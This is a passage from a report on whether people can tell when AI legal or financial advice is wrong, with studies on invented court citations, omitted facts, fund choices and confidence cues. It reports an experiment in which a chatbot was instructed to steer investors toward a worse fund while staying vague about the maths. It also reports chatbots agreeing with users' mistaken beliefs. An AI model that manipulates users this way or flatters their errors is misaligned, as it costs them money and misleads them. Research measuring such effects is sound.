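When participants didn't know who wrote the advice, they preferred GPT-4o's both times, though by no more than half a point. When they did know, the difference was not significant. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may feel they ought to trust a lawyer more, but the evidence that the labels changed anyone's preference is weak. Perhaps more importantly, every average in the table is near 7 out of 9, so participants were fairly willing to act on a stranger's one-paragraph legal advice, whoever wrote it.

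In the third experiment, 110 new participants used a six-point scale to guess whether a lawyer or GPT-4o wrote each answer. There was a 59% chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen answer by a lawyer as more likely to be by a lawyer than a randomly chosen GPT-4o answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could tell the two apart, but not well (d′ of about 0.3 under the usual assumptions).

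Participants probably recognized the style of the answers. GPT-4o's answers were shorter (124 words on average against 170) and scored as harder to read. A participant could use differences like these to tell the answers apart without knowing any law. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was accurate, so we can't tell from these results whether preferring GPT-4o's answers was a mistake.

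Correctly guessing which answer came from GPT-4o would not tell a reader which advice was right, as one pair of answers shows. Someone wanted to build a metal fence, but the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, but that limits on material or color may apply in a conservation area or national park, or to a listed building. Both answers cite legislation, but they would lead the person to do different things.

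### Invented citations in court

Court filings show what can happen when people act on AI output in their own disputes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate tracker for the UK alone had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

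Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lawyers therefore account for somewhat over a third of the total. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found a similar split in the US cases up to October 2025, with 160 involving self-represented people (58%) and 114 involving lawyers. Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers.

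The lawyers' cases suggest that a lack of legal knowledge doesn't fully explain why people miss wrong legal advice. An invented citation is one of the easiest legal errors to check, and lawyers know how to look up a case, but these lawyers evidently didn't look, or didn't look carefully. They did so despite the risk of heavy penalties. One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

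Some self-represented people may not have cared whether their citations were real. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Charlotin says many of the self-represented people US courts have fined are also vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring meritless cases. Their filings are weak evidence of whether an ordinary user would notice an error.

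The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions enter the database. In early April, OPB put the total at more than 1,200, but current figures imply about 1,400 cases by the end of March, which suggests that some decisions are added months late.

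### Checking citations automatically

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured how often free chatbots invent citations and whether AI can find the invented ones. They first combined several tracking efforts and found over 1,000 filings with invented citations. They then gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the roughly 8,000 resulting citations against legal databases.

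The rate of invented citations fell substantially between GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4o models, but later rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If each citation were independently fake at that rate, a document with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one fake. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so this result doesn't rule out Charlotin's explanation that newer models have reduced the number of cases.

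To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues inserted five kinds of errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before AI drafting was common. Together with some LLM-written case summaries, these excerpts made a benchmark of 1,300 items. The best results they describe came from GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web. It caught 82.8% of the errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching.

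| Error in the citation | What a person needs in order to find it | Share GPT-5 caught with search |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A case database | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | A case database | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | The text of the court's opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | The opinion, and the ability to understand it | 84.0% |
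| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

These are hit rates, so they don't show how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag a correct citation. The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Many opinions are available only through paid services, so people without lawyers may be unable to check a citation they suspect is wrong. Canada has a free database covering most court opinions, and Liu and colleagues argue that Canadian courts can therefore reasonably expect people without lawyers to confirm that a case exists.

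A tool that catches every invented case would still miss other legal errors. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that offers a free citation lookup, says different mistakes require different checks. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case takes a citator, a service lawyers usually pay for. Spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Hicks also describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so a user who looked them up would have found them all.

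### What the counts leave out

It is tempting to treat Charlotin's total as a measure of how often users miss errors, but several things determine it:

Recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing an invention × share of those that the filer fails to catch × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Only the third factor on the right measures detection, and the database gives only the product. Someone who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no trace in the court's records. Suppose 10,000 filings had contained invented citations and the filers had caught the problem in 9,000 of them. The courts would have received 1,000 bad filings, the same number as if only 1,000 had contained invented citations and nobody had caught any. The decline during 2026 is also hard to interpret, because better models would produce it even if users had become no more careful.

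Charlotin's database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings, according to his own description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Nobody knows precisely how many filings are AI-assisted, though the number has clearly grown.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, people represented themselves in about 11% of cases, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a well-organized account of the facts. Patent and securities cases showed almost no increase.

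Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They do not claim that AI caused the rise in self-representation, because everyone gained access to the new models at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

AI-text detectors can be badly wrong about legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings from Charlotin's database, the Stanford researchers estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from the county showed signs of AI drafting. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reports that detectors disproportionately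 flag the writing of non-native English speakers and that, in one test, paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether someone followed a chatbot's legal advice. A person might use a chatbot only to fix the grammar of a complaint, or might follow its legal advice but write every word themselves. Much legal advice also never leads to a filing. For example, a tenant who believes a chatbot's incorrect advice that they have no claim to their deposit will not sue.

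### Facts the user did not know to mention

A user can at least discover that a case is invented by checking public records. Many other wrong legal statements would be correct in a different place, at a different time or on different facts, so a user who looks them up may find sources that seem to confirm them.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they have 30 days to appeal a US federal civil judgment against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. The reverse mistake would be worse, because someone in a dispute with a private company who read that they had 60 days could find that number in an official rule and still lose the right to appeal.

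*Place Matters* (2025) found that LLMs invent legal facts more often for some places than for others, and suggests that the problem may be worse in much smaller jurisdictions. A user who has received good answers about one country's law would have no obvious sign that an answer about another country's law was less reliable.

Legal advice can also be wrong because the law has changed. John and colleagues gave their three chatbots ten cases that depended on a 2018 amendment to Indian law and on related recent decisions. GPT-5.2 answered 70% correctly, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, although all three had scored at least 80% on basic questions about forming a contract. Ten cases are too few for precise rates. If a chatbot applies the old rule, a user who checks its answer against an old web page will find that the two agree.

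Users can introduce an error themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build its answer on it. This seems to have happened with one of the questions that Schneiders and colleagues used. The person asking said their father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and gave advice about that law instead. The person asking would probably not have objected to GPT-4o's answer, because they had supplied the name of the law.

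Often, though, the problem is a fact that the user never mentions. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eight law students and eight students who had no legal background. The students read the claims and facts of real Chinese civil cases, with two minutes per case, and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Two legal experts had identified two details in each case that were needed to reach a firm conclusion.

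The law students included 86.6% of these details and the lay students 68.1%, although their messages were of similar length. The lay students left out at least one detail in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for the law students. The task partly tested memory. Real plaintiffs would remember their own disputes better, but they wouldn't have just read a court's orderly summary of the facts. Sixteen students is also a small sample, though they wrote 800 messages in total.

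Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to three LLMs and had another model sort the replies.

| Reply to a message with a key detail missing | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the information was inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave general advice for different possible facts | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice without discussing the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
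| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize how rarely the models' replies stated that a fact was missing. Advice that covers different possibilities can also alert a careful reader, so it seems fairer to add the first two rows together. Even then, roughly 60% to 70% of the replies gave no hint that a missing fact could change the answer.

In one of the messages, a man asked whether he could claim half of a house he had shared with his ex-wife. The deed named only her and her sister. He described his family's contributions but not exactly who had paid for what, and his share depended on that. GPT-5.4 asked him for the amounts. If it had instead predicted that he would win, he would have had little reason to doubt it, because he didn't know that the amounts mattered.

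Newer models still have this weakness. In the main LexPilot benchmark, Zhang and colleagues told models to ask a question whenever a consultation lacked something important. Claude Opus 5 was best at judging whether a consultation was complete, but scored only 0.72 out of 1. When key facts were missing at the start, the models' predictions of court verdicts were on average 23.84% worse than with full information, even though the models could ask a simulated user for those facts.

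### Real conversations about legal problems

People who use a chatbot for a legal problem usually consult other sources too. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of those had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

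Using several sources gives people a chance to notice an error, but they may not compare the answers. A person might turn to a friend for sympathy, get a form from a government website and ask a chatbot about the law. Some people also use a chatbot to check a human advisor. Among the 77 users who shared their conversations with the researchers, several had asked a chatbot whether their own lawyer was doing a good job.

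Reddit posts suggest that few people deliberately check AI legal advice. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analyzed 153 posts in which people described using AI legal advice for real problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority had compared answers from several models, and some had asked the forum to assess the advice before they acted on it. Most posts didn't mention checking. Some of these people may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their legal problems on Reddit are not typical of everyone who has one. Comparing models also works poorly if the user gives them all the same incomplete account of the facts.

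The JUSTICE conversations could eventually show more, because they include both users' questions and the chatbots' replies. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the replies, so nobody knows how many of the 77 users received wrong advice. They plan to interview participants next and to begin exploring whether people acted on the chatbots' advice.

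## Can people tell when financial advice is wrong?

Some financial advice is easier to test than medical or legal advice, because simple arithmetic can show which of two products is better. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment with such a choice. Participants had all the figures they needed to work out which of two funds was better, but about two-thirds of those whom a chatbot advised to choose the worse fund did so. Other financial advice is wrong only for the particular investor, so users have much less evidence that it is wrong.

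### Choosing between two funds

Participants received 100 experimental units of income in each of six periods. They first decided how much of each period's income to invest in a stock index, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

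This looks like a trade-off, but for any given payment one fund always pays more, whatever the index does:

Final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so an investor can leave it out of the comparison. For payments of 45 units, Fund A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and Fund B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For payments of 100 units, Fund A gives 89.2 and Fund B gives 91.2. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units, and Fund B is better above that.

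Greubel and colleagues ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. A group of 300 investors chose without advice, and 63.7% picked the better fund. Another 600 consulted a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, without knowing that it had instructions to steer each of them toward a randomly chosen fund. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instructions rather than from an inability to identify the better fund.

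| Advisor | Investors who chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Investors who chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human working as a financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

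The chatbot's users rejected 34.4% of the wrong advice and 12.8% of the right advice, for a d′ of about 0.73. The investors in the group without advice would have scored about the same if they had received recommendations and ignored them. They would have "rejected" 63.7% of the wrong ones and 36.3% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.70, so the users' score is not good evidence that they could detect errors in the advice. Talking to the chatbot apparently did little to change how well people judged the funds, but made them much more inclined to accept whatever it recommended (β rises from 1 to about 1.8).

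On these figures, users would do better with such a chatbot than without it if it was right more than about 55% of the time. GPT-5 mini would easily have been right more often than that if the researchers had let it answer honestly, but a chatbot that a company had instructed to sell the company's own, more expensive fund might not be.

Over 90% of the AI conversations mentioned fees. Each fund was cheaper on one of the two fees, so the chatbot could defend either recommendation with a true statement. An investor had to weigh both fees together to catch the error. The chatbot had instructions not to calculate anything unless the investor asked, and most investors sent it only one message.

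The investors also had little reason to do the calculation themselves, because picking the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units each time about 6 pence on average. A person choosing a pension fund could lose far more and might check more carefully. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors bought the more expensive of two nearly identical funds.

### Disclosed interests and human advisors

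In the bank version, another participant represented the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. The researchers told investors that the bank would earn a bonus based on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. They expected this to make investors more skeptical, but the results differed from those of the neutral chatbot by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

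This disclosure could not have helped investors much even if they had taken it seriously. It didn't reveal which fund the bank favored, and the chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time, so general suspicion would have led people to reject good advice along with bad. A more specific disclosure may not help much either. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots steered shoppers toward sponsored products, and explicitly labeling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

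Human advisors, who had the same £2.50 incentive, also misled many investors. Those without financial training were less persuasive than the chatbot, whether they promoted the better or the worse fund. People who said they worked as financial advisors came closer, and their results did not differ significantly from the chatbot's when they promoted the worse fund. That group had only 200 investors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people also miss bad financial advice when it comes from humans.

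### Investors who would have chosen well

Greubel and colleagues looked separately at people who had invested 67 units or more, for whom Fund B was better. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48.4% did. The researchers conclude that even people who make sound choices on their own are vulnerable to biased advice.

These investors may have understood the choice less well than their score suggests, though. Among people who had invested 66 units or less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and the other 71.9% also picked Fund B. Most people apparently preferred Fund B however much they had invested. Greubel and colleagues suggest that they may have just looked for the lower management fee, which resembles the charge that real funds advertise. Someone who picks the right fund by a rule of thumb has no calculation to check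 a chatbot's argument against when it recommends the other fund.

Users' ratings showed a faint sign that they noticed bad advice. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that companies could audit a chatbot when its ratings are unusually low. A difference of a third of a point might be detectable across hundreds of users, but 3.75 is still a favorable rating, and most people who got the bad advice followed it.

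### The extroverted advisor

In an earlier experiment, people were more satisfied with advisors that gave worse advice. Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people consult LLM advisors about investments, and reported the results in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, presented at the SIGIR computing conference in 2025. The advisors had to find out what each person wanted before giving personalized advice, and the researchers varied the advisors' personalities.

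The advisor could improve a person's decisions when it had correctly identified their preferences, but otherwise its advice made little difference or steered them toward unsuitable investments. Greubel and colleagues note that this can happen when preferences are ambiguous or conflicting. For example, a person might want both high growth and no risk of loss, and an advisor that accounted for only one of these wishes would give bad advice.

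Participants seemed insensitive to differences in the quality of advice. They preferred an extroverted advisor, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

This is limited evidence about whether people detect errors, because someone can enjoy talking to an advisor and still doubt its recommendations. The extroverted advisor also differed in both manner and quality of advice, so its popularity doesn't show whether its manner hid the errors or whether people would have missed them anyway. Experiments on warmth in other fields can better separate the effects of manner and quality.

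SlashGear's *Why You Should Think Twice About Asking ChatGPT For Financial Advice* appears to describe the same study. It reports that people trusted overconfident financial chatbots more than balanced ones, couldn't tell when the advice was bad, and got worse advice if they described their situation poorly. It attributes these findings to a journal called *Artificial Intelligence*, but all three match Takayanagi and colleagues' paper, and there is no sign of a separate study. If the two studies are the same, "overconfident" is SlashGear's word for an advisor that the researchers had made extroverted. An extroverted advisor can be chatty and enthusiastic without overstating how sure it is, so the report adds no evidence that people trust overconfidence.

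### Advice that does not suit the investor

SlashGear also describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5, Bing's version of GPT-4 and Google's Bard got most of a set of financial questions wrong, often because of arithmetic mistakes. Those systems are several generations old, but a chatbot with better arithmetic could still give advice that doesn't suit the person asking. An all-stock fund may be a good choice for a 30-year-old saving for retirement but a bad one for a 30-year-old who needs the money for a house next spring.

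Rules for human advisors treat this as a serious failure. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) explains that a suitable recommendation must reflect a client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash. Ross and Lo gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, and asked for a portfolio chosen from 20 products. They then worked out which facts about the client best predicted the recommendation.

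In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for between 57% and 88% of the weight, and income hardly mattered. The full version of GPT-5.4 weighted the client's characteristics more evenly. Web search helped in some respects but made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. Ross and Lo point out that checking individual answers would rarely reveal the problem, because each answer is fluent and plausible. Someone would have to compare the answers given to many clients to see that income has little effect.

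### How the wording of a question changes the advice

Real users add another difficulty because they choose what to tell the chatbot. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write to an LLM about their finances and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 virtual people from age 22. For each simulated year, they gave every virtual person a message written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the virtual person's own figures filled in. They sent the message to GPT-5.2 and simulated the virtual person following its advice.

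Most of the advice was sensible. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. Nearly all of the simulated people invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and gradually reduced their stock holdings after about age 45. GPT-5.2's replies also covered topics that people had not asked about. For example, 84% of the replies discussed keeping some money easily available, which only 6% of respondents had mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

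Older models did worse in a different test. *Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, compared portfolios from ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Gemini and Copilot with a fund covering the whole world's stock market. It found that the portfolios had higher fees and extra risks, such as too much money in US companies. Choukhmane and colleagues instead compared advice with economic theory and with what people actually do.

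De Silva says AI advice is imperfect but better than the ways many people make financial decisions now, such as asking friends and family (Blumberg, 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*). If so, many users would gain by following it even if they could never spot a mistake.

However, they would not all gain equally. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using messages from only one group of people at a time, the virtual people ended up with different amounts of money depending on which group's messages were used.

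| Whose messages the simulation used | Average wealth at 60, compared with the opposite group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower savings |
| Women | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |

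To find out why women got different advice, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". About two-thirds of the difference in diversified stock holdings came from what men and women had written, and the rest came from the stated gender, because GPT-5.2 recommended less stock when an identical message included "I am a woman".

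Users see only the answer to their own message, so they can't notice any of this. Even a suspicious user who tried both labels would probably learn nothing, because the model's advice varies between attempts. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The label changed the recommended share of diversified stocks by only about half a percentage point. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 2,000 attempts with each label.

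It's also debatable whether these differences are errors. Holding less stock is reasonable for someone who wants less risk, and having more money at 60 is not everyone's goal. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) notes that the differences may reflect reasonable assumptions about what men and women prefer, or biases in the model's training data. It suggests that, ideally, users would be shown the assumptions behind the advice. They could then at least correct a wrong one, such as an assumption that they are cautious.

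### Unsuitable advice that sounds prudent

Some of GPT-5.2's advice departed from economic theory but would probably seem responsible to a lay user. When a simulated person lost their job, income fell by roughly half, and the model recommended cutting spending by about the same proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. Under standard theory, people should use their savings in this situation. In more than 98% of cases, the model also recommended that retirees withdraw 4% of their assets or less, which is slower than they should under the theory. But many human advisors use a 4% rule, so a user who looked it up would find plenty of support for it. Experts could also reasonably disagree with the theory.

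More information improves some of this advice. Respondents used an average of 43 words to describe their finances, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. As with legal questions, lay users often don't know which facts to include. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan. When the researchers wrote a detailed message themselves, spending under the model's advice fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The model still didn't tell people to rebalance their investments by restoring the intended mix after prices changed.

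A chatbot may also fail to correct a mistaken belief that the user already holds. Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross built a chatbot on GPT-4o for *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) to challenge common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market. They gave it finance professors' reasoning about each one. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that this chatbot produced a large and lasting change in people's beliefs. An ordinary chatbot had about as much effect as asking people to pause and think again, partly because it tended to agree with them.

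These results are encouraging for financial education, but they don't show that people can recognize good advice. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment also changed their choices after talking to a chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

### Why results teach investors little

People can struggle to learn from experience which financial advice was bad, because investment results usually arrive late and luck affects them more than most advice does.

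The choice between the two funds is an example of how luck can hide even a definite mistake. For someone who invested 100 units each time, choosing the worse fund reduced the investment's final value by 2.2%. Whether the index rose or fell in the first period changed that value by more than 5%, and five more periods followed. Someone who chose the worse fund in a good market would finish well ahead of someone who chose the better fund in a bad market.

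Outside the laboratory, the cost of a mistake also builds up slowly. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges half a percentage point more per year than an equivalent one. On $10,000, the extra charge is about $50 in the first year, and the balance can change by that much on an ordinary day in the stock market. After 30 years, the investor will have about 14% less than they would have had in the equivalent fund, and may not remember where the recommendation came from.

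Unsuitable advice can be even harder to learn from, because it often does no harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to keep next year's house deposit in stocks will probably make money if the market rises, and may then trust the chatbot more. Another person might follow sound advice to hold a diversified fund for the long term, lose a fifth of their money in the first year, and conclude that the chatbot was wrong.

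Choukhmane and colleagues could measure the effect of different advice because they gave each group of virtual people the same job losses, pay rises and market returns. A real investor gets one set of results and never learns what the other advice would have earned. In experiments on feedback, participants soon find out whether the advice was right, which makes learning much easier than it is with a pension.

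## Why do fluent and confident answers pass as correct?

When results arrive too late to expose bad advice, users have to judge the answer itself. Lay users often can't judge its content, so they look for cues in the answer or its source that suggest it is correct, such as a confident tone, a long explanation or a citation. Relying on cues makes sense with human advisors, who often hesitate when they don't know something. LLMs tend to give right and wrong answers in the same manner, so cues are much less useful for judging their advice.

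### When a cue is informative

A cue is informative only if right answers have it more often than wrong answers do. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change a user's mind:

Odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose a human advisor is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. She sounds confident in 90% of her right answers but only 45% of her wrong ones. When she sounds confident, the odds double to 8 to 1, and the chance that she is right rises to 89%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 80% of the time but sounds confident in 95% of both its right and its wrong answers. When it sounds confident, the odds are still 4 to 1. A user who gives the chatbot's confidence as much weight as the human's will trust the chatbot too much.

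In signal detection terms, the chatbot's confidence can change a user's response bias but can't improve sensitivity.

Psychologists have found that people tend to mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, for truth. For example, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before or if the print is easy to read. LLMs write grammatical, well-organized prose whether or not the facts are right, so processing fluency is an obvious explanation for why people accept LLMs' mistakes. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), which proposes a framework for studying AI hallucinations, similarly suggests that the authoritative style of hallucinations may invite trust or shallow processing.

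But people don't always trust the answer that is easier to read. They were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's legal answers than on lawyers' answers, even though GPT-4o's scored as harder to read. Readability formulas mostly count long words and long sentences, so they may miss other things that make a text feel easy, such as a clear order. The main experiments on cues in AI answers have varied length, tone or stated confidence rather than ease of reading, so they don't directly test whether processing fluency explains people's trust.

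The conversational setting may also matter. Blanchard and colleagues note that people in a cooperative conversation seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. They also note that an LLM's wrong answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as its right ones. A wrong answer that reads like a right one doesn't prompt the user to question it.

### Relevance, citations and exam results

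An answer that directly addresses the question seems more likely to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that is true by giving 15 models 737 legal questions that required a written answer. LLMs, including one of the 15, then scored each of the 11,055 answers from 0 to 1 on relevancy (how directly it addressed the question) and correctness (how well its facts matched an expert's reference answer).

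The models' average relevancy ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but no model averaged more than 0.451 for correctness. Across individual answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models with the most relevant answers seemed less correct than the others, although 15 models are too few to be sure.

Because LLMs scored the relevancy, this correlation doesn't show what human readers would have thought of the answers. But it suggests that even a reader who could judge an answer's relevance perfectly would learn almost nothing from it about whether the answer was right. Despite the low correctness scores, a legal team that read a sample without knowing which model had written each answer considered 41.8% useful to a practicing lawyer. The models had no internet access, which made questions about recent law especially hard.

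Seven of the ten questions the models did worst on asked for an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a particular ruling or which article of a statute applied. A sentence with the wrong judge's name is just as fluent and relevant as one with the right name, so a wrong answer can look as good as a correct one.

Citations were also a poor guide. GPT-5.4 checked 5,140 references to specific legal provisions in a subset of the answers. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as references to real provisions that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as references to provisions that didn't exist. A user who checked only whether each provision existed would have found almost nothing wrong. A legal team that reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of GPT-5.4's judgments about whether an answer contained a bad citation. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for a much smaller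 model from Nvidia.

Some users compare chatbots and take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Manrique and colleagues also gave the models 305 multiple-choice questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model's answer (90.5%). Agreement among all 15 was a good sign, since they were all right on 95 questions and all wrong on only five, but few people consult that many chatbots.

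People can also take a chatbot's exam results as a cue, but these can mislead them about its written answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. Their weaknesses included incorrect citations and poor legal argument. Manrique and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of question, although models that did better on one generally did better on the other. Exam results can therefore help users choose between chatbots, but are less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

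Karp and colleagues also had LLMs grade the exam, and the grades often differed from the official examiners' grades. LLM graders usually have a reference answer to compare with, which lay users lack. People treat length as a sign of quality, and earlier research that the paper reviews found that LLM graders also tend to favor long answers.

### Stated confidence

LLMs have some information about when they are likely to be wrong, but their answers don't usually convey it. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of people who saw only the model's written explanation.

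The 301 US participants each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

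In the first experiment, participants read the models' usual explanations. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Using the model's own confidence | Using participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
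| GPT-4o, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

Under the usual assumptions, the participants' figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 and the models' to about 1. Much of the information that could have helped participants detect errors was therefore missing from the explanations or hard to recognize in them.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to begin their explanations by saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants gave higher probabilities when the model sounded surer. The researchers had assigned this wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so it changed participants' response bias but couldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

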